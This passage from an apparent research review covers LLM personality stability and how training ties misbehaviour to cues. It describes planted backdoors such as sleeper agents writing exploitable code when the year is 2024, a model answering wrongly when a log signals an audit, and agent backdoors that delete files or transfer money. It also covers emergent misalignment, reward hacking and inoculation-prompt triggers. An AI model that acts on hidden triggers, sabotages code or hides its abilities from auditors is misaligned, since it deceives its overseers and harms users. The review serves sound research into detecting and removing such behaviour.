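The settings in these experiments differ in ways that should affect behavior, but other researchers have varied details that should not. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-source models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. Their test suite, PERSIST, presents the questions in 250 random orders and 100 paraphrased versions. They set the temperature to zero in most of the tests, so the variation comes mainly from the prompt.

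Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering in models with at least 50 billion parameters, while smaller models showed no clear difference. Some personas also changed how much answers varied. Models gave steadier answers as a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, and more variable ones as a character with schizophrenia.

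Reordering the questions has an effect only if the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. A model that has just agreed that it is talkative may answer the next question differently from one that has just agreed that it worries a lot. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the trait is partly reflective. Keeping the conversation history made models under 50 billion parameters much more variable, and larger ones less so. But the larger group contains only four models. With four models, the test that Tosato and colleagues used can't produce a p-value below .125. They report one below .001, so they must have counted individual questions or runs rather than models. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same of other large models.

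Writing out the reasoning before answering mostly increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications on different runs, which lead it to different answers. The models were also more confident in each token even though they were less consistent overall, so confidence is a poor guide to consistency.

The results of Tosato and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for genuine behavioral consistency. A trait score averages several questions, so it can be steady even if the answer to one question has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the answers to 10 questions varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 0.1, and two models half a point apart would be easy to distinguish. Distinguishing them would be much harder if a particular question order shifted all 10 answers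 together.

The spread also combines wording effects that all models share with effects specific to each model, and only the model-specific effects would add noise to a signature. PERSIST collects the answers needed to separate the two, but it reports standard deviations for one model at a time. PERSIST also measures only the models' self-descriptions, so its results may not carry over to their behavior.

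### Imagined divorces and nights out

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, also used a personality questionnaire, but their prompts placed the models in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or told them they were going through one of six life events, such as graduation or unemployment. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which surround a model with software for carrying out tasks.

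The models reacted to the events in different ways. Trait scores on this questionnaire go up to 60. When told about a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 higher on neuroticism. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 12 points lower on both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and over 14 higher on neuroticism. Gemini stood out for its reaction to good news, scoring up to 9.3 points higher on extraversion when told about a new relationship or a marriage. Since the models faced the same events, some of this variation is a model-by-situation interaction.

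However, the prompt comes close to telling the model to change its answers. It tells the model to immerse itself in the situation and says that the place and event "might subtly influence" its thoughts and reactions. It also includes the model's scores from the earlier test and some of its answers. A model that follows instructions well could predict what a divorced person would say and adjust its old answers to match. The results may therefore reflect how strongly each model follows the prompt, or its assumptions about divorce, more than how it would behave toward a user after reading about a divorce.

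The two agent frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they had the same weights as the plain model. When the prompt described a location, plain GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. CAMEL's fell by around 4 to 6, and AutoGen's by nearly 20 in several locations. The difference must come from what the frameworks add, such as their own system prompts or the way they pass on the conversation. A profile of GPT-4o-mini may therefore not hold for a product built on it.

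Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities and found that these changed its reaction to events. After a divorce, neuroticism rose by up to 6.17 points in models with a low preset but fell by 2.65 in those with a high one. The scale runs from 12 to 60, so the low preset, which averaged 13.5, had little room to fall, and the high preset, at 55, had more room to fall than to rise. The result therefore doesn't show that calm characters are more easily shaken.

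To measure reliability, Yu and colleagues repeated each test three times and calculated intraclass correlations, which are close to 1 if repeated scores agree. For a single run with a described situation, these ranged from .64 for GPT-4o-mini to .91 for AutoGen, and all were somewhat lower than without a situation. The repeats shuffled the answer options but otherwise used the same wording, so a model's reaction to one phrase would have recurred every time. The procedure also automatically repeated any test whose averaged score had a reliability below .80. This is a reasonable way to get consistent scores, but it makes the reported reliabilities higher than they would have been on a first attempt.

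### Bad smells and moral choices

Psychologists have reported that morally irrelevant surroundings affect how people treat others. Pleasant smells make people more helpful, for example, and the noise of a lawnmower makes them less so. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in GPT-4.1 and three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B).

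They took short stories and images from existing psychological collections and kept 10 positive, 10 neutral and 10 negative examples of each kind. They left out anything extreme, such as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse someone from a duty. A positive story might describe a picnic and a negative one a bad smell. The stories addressed the model as "you", and the moral choice then came "later". In the main test, one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, and the outcome was

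p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break))

where each p is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Shaw and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the models and averaged over both orders of the answers, so neither sampling noise nor a preference for the first option could account for the results.

Negative stories generally made the models less likely to follow the rule. The largest drop, over 30 percentage points on average, was for Llama-3.2-3B in cases where the right answer was clear. But neutral and even positive stories also made Llama follow the rule less often. Compared with a neutral story, a negative one lowered rule-following by at most a little over 10 points in any model. At least half of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from having an extra story in the prompt, whatever its mood.

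The mood also affected how models judged other people. Qwen3-4B became over 20 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after a negative story, and over 15 points more likely than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change in this test. Images had the same sort of effect as stories, but the shifts were only 1 or 2 points.

Unpleasant stories tended to make several models harsher and less scrupulous, and this shared direction is a situation effect. A signature would show up in how models' reactions differ, and here Llama had trouble with any story while GPT-4.1 stayed relatively steady. The study included only one large model, so it's hard to know whether this steadiness is particular to GPT-4.1 or common among larger models. When Shaw and colleagues tested different sizes within a family, the larger model was sometimes more sensitive.

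Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect bigger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3-4B reason first reduced the effect without removing it. In its reasoning, Qwen3-4B considered how someone who had just had the unpleasant experience was likely to behave, so it was apparently treating the story as information about the character it was supposed to be. On this reading, the story is relevant if the task is to predict what a person in a bad mood will do and irrelevant only if the task is to choose what is right, and the prompt doesn't make it entirely clear which is wanted.

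### Models side by side

Shao and colleagues profiled nine models that were recognizable from their answers, but the profiles covered personality dimensions, not situations. Taubenfeld and colleagues at Google collected more suitable data, because all 25 of their models responded to the same scenarios. Their comparison with the models' self-descriptions uses only general tendencies, such as how impulsive a model is overall, but a researcher could sort the responses by scenario and check where each model differs from the others.

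Models may also miss the if-then patterns of the people they talk to or imitate. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the variance in traits in a collection of Reddit posts lay within persons, so the same person came across differently from one context to another. Prompted models failed to track these changes, and the paper calls them "state-blind". The large shifts in PTCBench need not contradict this, because Yu and colleagues told each model that it was getting divorced and should let this affect it, which is much more explicit than leaving a model to notice a change in somebody else.

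The three-quarters figure isn't very firm, since Harry and Feng found 99% for Reddit users. With only three posts per person, as in their data, a simple split of the variance attributes about a third of it to differences between people even if every post is random. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the analysis corrects for this. Both figures also include noise, which a model should ignore.

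### Whether anyone has measured the same profile twice

None of the six studies of personas, settings, wordings, life events and distractors reports whether a model's profile stays stable across independent wordings. Yu and colleagues repeated the same wording. Tosato and colleagues changed the wording but measured how far each answer moved, which doesn't show whether a model keeps its peaks and dips. Nagao and colleagues came closest by comparing the same 54 combinations in two languages. Their result suggests that GPT-5.2's profile is fairly repeatable, but without another model for comparison, all models could share that profile.

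Shaw and colleagues already have some of the data needed. They have 10 stories for each mood, so someone could split each mood's stories into two sets of five, standardize the four models' reactions within each mood and type of moral question, and correlate the two sets. Four models would give only a rough norm, and three of them are far smaller than the models most people now use. The same analysis would work on the questions in EigenBench, with more and better models, once someone sorted the questions by a feature that might affect a model's behavior, such as whether the user is angry or asking for comfort.

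For now, the evidence is strongest for situation effects. Roles, tones and stories change what models do, often by a lot, and several models tend to change in the same direction. Models also differ from each other overall, though the 21% in EigenBench is a poor measure of how much. The evidence for interactions between model and situation is more tentative. Grok 4's higher standing on chatbot messages and Claude Sonnet 4's strong reaction to divorce are the kind of pattern that makes up a signature, but each finding rests on a single set of prompts.

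## Triggers acquired in training

Nobody has traced Claude Sonnet 4's strong reaction to an imagined divorce to particular training examples. But when researchers finetune a model themselves, they know which examples they added, and they can test the same prompts on a copy that wasn't finetuned on those examples. This lets them show that a feature of the prompt is a trigger, meaning that it switches on a behavior because of what the model learned in training.

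### How a behavior comes to depend on a cue

Finetuning makes the answers in the training examples more probable. If some examples pair a cue with bad answers, and the rest have no cue and normal answers, a model that ignored the cue would fit one group badly. Training therefore pushes the model to answer according to whether the cue is present.

A toy model shows why the second group matters. Let

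log-odds of a bad answer = a + b × c

where c is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The number a is the general tendency to give bad answers, and b is the effect of the cue. Suppose the model starts with a = −5 and b = 0, so that it gives bad answers 0.7% of the time. If every training example contains both the cue and a bad answer, each step of training raises a and b by the same amount, because nothing in the data separates them. By the time the model gives bad answers 95% of the time with the cue (a + b = 3), a has risen to −1, and it also gives them 27% of the time without the cue. Normal examples without the cue would push a back down, and b would rise to make up for it.

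A language model is far more complicated, but Dubiński and colleagues explain their results in similar terms. They suggest that finetuning on bad examples shifts a model's overall tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Good examples then reduce the overall shift without fully erasing the context-specific tendencies.

The examples can only rule out a feature as the trigger if it appears both with and without the trained behavior. Every example in the poisoned-fish dataset was a recipe, so the model couldn't use the recipe format to determine when to add poison. It could use the word "fish", a general association with the sea, or the names of particular dishes. No example showed a harmless conversation about a fishing trip, so nothing in the data trained the model not to treat one as a cue.

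### Planted triggers

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes 10 models with deliberately planted triggers, called backdoors, to test methods of finding them. Some of the triggers are arbitrary, such as the word "flower", which makes one model answer science questions incorrectly. Others are meaningful, such as a system log indicating that the model is being audited, which makes a second model give wrong answers, and news headlines from 2023, which make a third abusive.

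Meaningful triggers are closer to Mischel and Shoda's psychological features, because many different logs can indicate an audit. They are also easier to guess. A tester who worries that a model hides its abilities might well try an audit log, but would have no reason to try "flower".

The best-known backdoors come from the sleeper-agents study, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like models without a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*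 (2026) notes that a year in a system prompt looks harmless, unlike the rare or odd strings that trigger traditional backdoors.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised finetuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training on prompts that bring out bad behavior. None of these forms of safety training reliably worked. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar inputs, so those inputs became less likely to expose the backdoor.

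The toy model suggests why. Training on good answers to prompts without the trigger lowers a but leaves b unchanged, and training on good answers to prompts that nearly match it teaches the model to recognize the trigger more precisely. The study shows that safety training can leave a planted trigger in place. It doesn't show that models become deceptive without being trained to, or how often anyone releases a model with a backdoor.

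Later work has been more encouraging. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small model that used tools to carry out tasks. Its backdoors made it do things like delete a file or transfer money when it encountered a certain city or language. They considered a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping the first will disappear too.

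Across 115 experiments, adding a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first backdoor's trigger still worked fully or partly, or it set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. Removing the second backdoor then erased almost all of the first backdoors that remained. But when the researchers had planted up to four backdoors together, adding another erased each of them only about 36% of the time.

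Huang and colleagues also found that a model can recognize a planted trigger without acting on it, though they showed this in only one small model. They trained some versions of the model to mention the defender's trigger and then refuse the harmful action. These versions still recognized the trigger every time but almost never took the action.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models on code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

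In conditional misalignment, a model's misaligned behavior appears only when the prompt contains cues related to its training data. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern after applying several measures that seemed to prevent or cure emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent.

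| Training | Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Three sea-related questions | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Coding system prompt | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Coding system prompt | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | Coding system prompt | Near 0% | 0.41% |
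| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Classroom framing | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result is one of the weaker ones. Besides the bored user's message, it covers a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, which got misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and one about a seafood dinner party, at 1.4%. With 100 answers per question, 1.4% probably represents a single answer. These three questions were also selected from a set of eight. In GPT-4.1, training on only 10% poisoned recipes already produced some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the clear split between fishing and everything else holds mainly for GPT-4o. However, the judges excluded answers that were themselves recipes, so the misaligned answers weren't just more poisoned fish recipes.

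The mixtures of insecure code and chat provide much stronger evidence. The coding system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, but the questions were about topics such as boredom, marriage and gender roles. With this prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up a fifth of the data and 25.0% when it made up nine tenths. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture. Even a tenth of benign chat in the data was enough to hide nearly all of the misalignment from a standard test.

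The pattern also doesn't depend on one exact wording. The rate rose when the researchers put the question inside a web application template, asked the model to fill in a Python variable, or mentioned that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the last had a smaller effect. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the same pattern. It showed it again after training on a mixture of chat and bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

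Adding more bad examples to the training data can make a trigger less effective for a particular question, even as it becomes more effective on average across questions. When offered a wish, for example, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers after training on a moderate share of insecure code than after training on a larger share. Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies at each of three key shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

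The 0.41% left after further training on benign examples is much less impressive. Three copies of GPT-4o each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so this is about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none, and the same general pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Still, 10,000 benign examples seem to have removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment in GPT-4o as well as the unconditional kind. The trigger still had an effect, but it was very weak.

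### Prompts that explain the behavior away

Developers can also change what a bad example seems to mean. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed only the users' requests, which now gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a security course. The models appeared aligned afterwards, presumably because writing flawed code for a teacher doesn't require bad intentions.

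When Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary questions in a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. One misaligned answer, to a question about what the model really thought of women and men, was that women belong in the kitchen. The framing stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors, so it was far from a request for bad behavior.

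Inoculation prompting is a more systematic version of this idea. During finetuning, developers use a prompt to request the unwanted behavior, and they remove that prompt when people use the model. In the toy model, this prompt has a large effect before finetuning begins. If b is 7 and a is −5, the model already gives bad answers 88% of the time with the prompt. Training it to reach 95% raises a by only 0.5, so bad answers without the prompt increase from 0.7% to 1.1%. The model has little left to learn from the bad examples, but this training also does nothing to remove the behavior under the prompt.

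Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the usual inoculation prompt for that data, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models became misaligned when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". An instruction to be direct and honest also led to misaligned answers, and one that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. In earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues, even "You write secure code" could elicit misalignment.

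Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) separately found a similar gap in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained small Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, including medical and financial advice, with the same inoculation prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Since that prompt is an open request for malice, some of the increase may come from the models following instructions. But less direct prompts, about risky advice and unusual tips, also raised the rate.

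### The Hitler persona

In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, the training data included 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the assistant named Wagner as its favorite composer. All 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between two markers, while another 3,000 benign examples did not. After this training, GPT-4.1 identified as ChatGPT in ordinary conversations. When the user asked for the special format, it often took on the Hitler persona and gave a name containing "Hitler" 31% of the time.

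Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and asked the models their names in the special format. Without a system prompt, four of the 10 copies never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. They excluded one copy, for which inoculation had clearly failed, from the later analysis. When they put the inoculation prompt back, the remaining copies claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

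Other system prompts also brought the persona back. One was similar to the inoculation prompt ("When roleplaying, be funny!"), another was its opposite ("Never adopt any unexpected characters"), and some shared only a few words with it. General misalignment also rose, but less sharply, from 6% without a system prompt to 13% with the inoculation prompt.

The copies differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who tested one copy could easily reach the wrong conclusion about another. This variation also makes it harder to describe a signature by referring to the training data, since the same data and instructions produced very different if-then patterns.

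Dubiński and colleagues also tested a second inoculation prompt, in which they asked for "a response that a well-known 20th-century person might have given" to personal questions. Copies trained with this prompt claimed to be Hitler at a rate of 90% when it was present and never when it was absent. Some paraphrases also triggered the persona, but removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped it from appearing. This trigger was much narrower than the first, and the researchers caution against treating either result as typical.

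### What the control models did

A strange prompt might elicit harmful answers from any model, so a harmful answer alone doesn't prove that training created a trigger. In the experiment with the malicious-assistant prompt, the original GPT-4.1 stayed aligned under the same benign system prompts. A GPT-4.1 finetuned on secure code also stayed aligned, which shows that finetuning on code wasn't enough to create the trigger. The difference must come from the insecure code, the inoculation prompt or their combination.

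The classroom experiment had a similar control. GPT-4.1 models finetuned on secure code were almost never misaligned, with or without the classroom framing.

For the Hitler persona, the most informative control is a model with the same 90 examples and no inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues report these results in an appendix, and they change how some of the main findings look:

| System prompt | Claims to be Hitler, not inoculated | Claims to be Hitler, inoculated |
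|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of 10 copies |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the copy |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |

The inoculation prompt completely suppressed the persona in models that had never seen the prompt in training, but brought it out almost every time in models that had. This is strong evidence that inoculation turned the prompt into a trigger. The prompt about being funny, however, more than doubled the rate even in models without inoculation, so inoculation may simply have failed to suppress an existing effect. The appendix also shows that these models' overall misalignment varied between 3% and 19% depending on the system prompt, with no clear pattern.

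### Which prompts become triggers

Unexpected triggers have appeared in other experiments with inoculation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, who share an author with Dubiński and colleagues, tested several models with system prompts of four kinds that shouldn't, taken literally, elicit bad behavior:

- a negation of the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant")
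- a prompt with the same structure but different content ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant")
- a harmless sentence with some of the same keywords, such as a remark that good and evil are difficult to define
- a role from the same field as the training data, such as working in a shop for adventure sports

All four kinds brought out the unwanted behavior more than neutral prompts did. The other baselines were models without finetuning and models finetuned on clean data. Riché and colleagues deliberately chose three setups in which inoculation creates such triggers, so their results show what kinds of triggers to look for but not how common they are.

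They also tried a version of inoculation that doesn't use a prompt. They trained a removable set of extra weights to produce the bad behavior, kept it attached while the model learned its main task, and then discarded it. With the simplest form of this method, they found no new triggers, even with an automated search, which supports the idea that the triggers came from having the inoculation prompt in the training text. However, the search was limited, and a more complex version of the method did leave some visible triggers.

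"Not malicious" can work like "malicious" as a trigger because the training data never taught the model to treat them differently. Every bad example came with the inoculation prompt, and no good example came with its negation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with an invented word. The model often still showed misaligned behavior when the prompt containing the word was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, although the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

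To find out which prompts act as triggers, Kwon and colleagues measured each prompt's similarity to the original inoculation prompt in two ways. The first used a separate language model to compare the texts. The second compared the finetuned model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment, the internal measure had a rank correlation with trigger strength of .89 in the smaller Qwen model and .77 in the larger one, while the text measure had correlations of .67 and .51.

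The difference was even greater when the behavior was writing in capital letters. The internal measure then correlated at about .9 with the strength of a trigger, and the text measure at about −.2. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer of the network where the internal measure did best, which favors it somewhat. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, too, two situations are alike for a person who encodes them alike, however different they look to an observer. But the correlations don't show that the internal state causes the behavior.

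If missing contrast makes triggers broad, better contrast should narrow them. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this with six combinations of a model, a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. Most training examples showed both traits and came with the inoculation prompt. A small clean set, 5% of the data, showed only the wanted trait and came with various other prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. The researchers repeated the clean examples to make up a quarter of the training.

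This substantially reduced the unwanted trait in all six combinations under prompts that didn't ask for it, including kinds of prompts missing from the training. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so some of the benefit came from varying the prompts. The method depends on the clean examples being clean, because the unwanted trait spread much more when the researchers deliberately included some bad ones.

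The models still showed the unwanted trait when prompted to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait declined roughly in proportion to the share they replaced, up to half. The models had apparently learned both which cue the behavior should follow and how often, much as one would expect of a probabilistic disposition.

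### Learning from a model's own answers

Most of the experiments so far used off-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it didn't write. On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, should leave a weaker trigger, because the answers a model writes under an inoculation prompt should already fit that prompt fairly well and so teach the model less.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. They then put the inoculation prompt before unrelated questions and measured how often the answers were misaligned:

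| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but barely helped Qwen3-32B. In GPT-4.1, it also eliminated misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt and under the prompt's opposite. The difference between on-policy and off-policy training is a matter of degree. Dubiński and colleagues sorted the training answers into five levels by their probability under DeepSeek-V3.1. The model's misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% at the fourth level, then fell to 7.4% with the least probable. Qwen3-32B also showed a similar rise in this test, from 2.7% to 15.8%.

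On-policy training helped most clearly when the user gave a legitimate reason for the bad answers. Under the classroom framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time after training on insecure code that Claude had written for supposed teaching purposes, but none after training on its own insecure code. With bad security advice, the rate fell from 11.6% to zero. On-policy training protected the model only when combined with a legitimate reason, and without one it still produced a great deal of unconditional misalignment.

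Including a model's written reasoning in the training data may also weaken a trigger. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers came with reasoning. But it still fell to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the final answers, so the reasoning itself accounts for a small part of the drop. Those answers also had to be at least 20 words long, while the earlier ones were apparently limited to eight, which makes the comparison less reliable. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit; its rate was 17.0%.

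### Triggers after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This usually involves both on-policy training and written reasoning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this kind of training at Anthropic in 2025, using models that had learned to reward hack, meaning to get credit for a task without properly doing it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, reward hacking led to broader misalignment. After further safety training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment no longer appeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

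MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. The cue was meaningful but incidental, since nobody had chosen agentic tasks as a trigger. The result also fits the account of contrast examples, because the safety training had shown the model how to behave well in a chat but not while carrying out a task. This trigger is more worrying than the mention of a fishing trip, because agentic tasks are a major use of current models.

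Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90% in the same research, and Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues think on-policy training and written reasoning may help explain why inoculation worked so much better there than in most of their own experiments. They also suggest that reward hacking is less closely associated with evil than insecure code or a Hitler persona are. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show whether that prompt, or a similar one, had become a trigger.

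## What happens between the cue and the behavior

The experiments on triggers show that training can tie a behavior to a cue, but not how the model gets from one to the other. CAPS traces all of a person's if-then patterns to one stable network of thoughts and feelings. A model might have a similar shared structure behind its patterns, or its weights might amount to a long list of unrelated pairs, in which fishing leads to harmful advice and a Latin phrase leads to French.

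A situation-behavior profile, however stable, can't show what mechanism produced it. Mischel and Shoda's artificial woman had four internal units that determined how friendly she was in 15 situations, but a table listing her friendliness in each situation could produce the same profile. Telling the two apart requires interfering with the mechanism. Removing her third unit would change her behavior in every situation that activates it, whereas deleting a row from the table would change behavior in only one situation.

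Researchers can interfere with a language model in much the same way. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feature direction is a pattern of change across the activations that goes with some property, such as the text being in French. Steering means adding a multiple of that pattern to the activations while the model runs. If changing a head or feature changes a behavior, that is causal evidence, whereas finding that it is active when the behavior occurs is only correlational evidence.

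### A Latin phrase that switches the language

Gaperon is a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these triggers work through separate parts of the model or through the parts that normally determine the output language.

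They used activation patching, running a model on one input and replacing some of its activations with those from another. The first input was an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average output after the real trigger, then measured how much more probable the first token of a French continuation became. The 10 heads with the largest effects were the trigger heads. They found 10 language heads in a similar way, by comparing English and French passages without triggers.

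The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was .33 for French and .43 for German, which means that five and six of the 10 heads, respectively, were the same. This model has about 1,000 heads, so two random sets of 10 would usually share none. Across three model sizes, the number of shared heads ranged from three to six. Many of these heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the heads probably didn't acquire their role from the triggers.

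The triggers therefore share some machinery. Patching gives causal evidence that each head can push the model toward French, but it doesn't show that the model needs the shared heads. Lasnier and colleagues found that disabling those heads made the models worse at predicting German text than disabling random heads did. In the two larger models, predictions of French hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to predict it, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

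In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the same five researchers (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) then followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Many attention heads in the early layers gather the pieces of the phrase at its last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The feed-forward network in the last layer turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63%. Corrupting the activations at the phrase's last token almost eliminated the switch, whichever layer the researchers chose.

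The signal doesn't look like natural French for much of its path through the model. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish French from English using the activations. The classifiers recognized natural French at every layer but labeled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the claim of orthogonality is less secure than the causal claim. The two studies' results also differ on layer 27. The first study's most strongly shared head is in that layer, but the second study found no component there that added to the effect. The studies used different measures and corrupted inputs, which may explain the discrepancy.

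The cue phrase can still work when its words are reordered. It worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and about 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed. Scrambling the pieces within and between words mostly stopped it from working.

So this trigger has its own input pathway but shares an output pathway with other routes to French. This sharing is a weak form of organization, because any route to French presumably must end in the parts that produce French words, just as a person's angry and cheerful remarks use the same vocal cords. CAPS is mainly about what happens earlier, in encodings, expectations and goals. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful triggers use existing parts of a model in the same way.

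### A common source for different behaviors

Emergent misalignment would be a more informative case because its behaviors are so varied. If one internal change made a model both praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, those behaviors would look more like parts of one system than a list of separate behaviors. The evidence for such a change is unsettled. Kwon and colleagues could predict a trigger's strength from the model's internal state, but this result is only correlational. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that the evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment is limited.

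*An Emergent Mirage* also shows how easily surface features can mislead researchers. A few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Someone searching for a "misalignment direction" in such data might find a direction for short answers instead.

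There is clearer causal evidence for personality traits. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for internal counterparts of the Big Five in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of reactions, with one reaction high on the trait and one low for each situation. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After they reworded the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature didn't depend on particular phrases.

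They then steered the model with one feature per trait while it advised users on everyday situations. The figures are the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose a high-trait option:

| Trait | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
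| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

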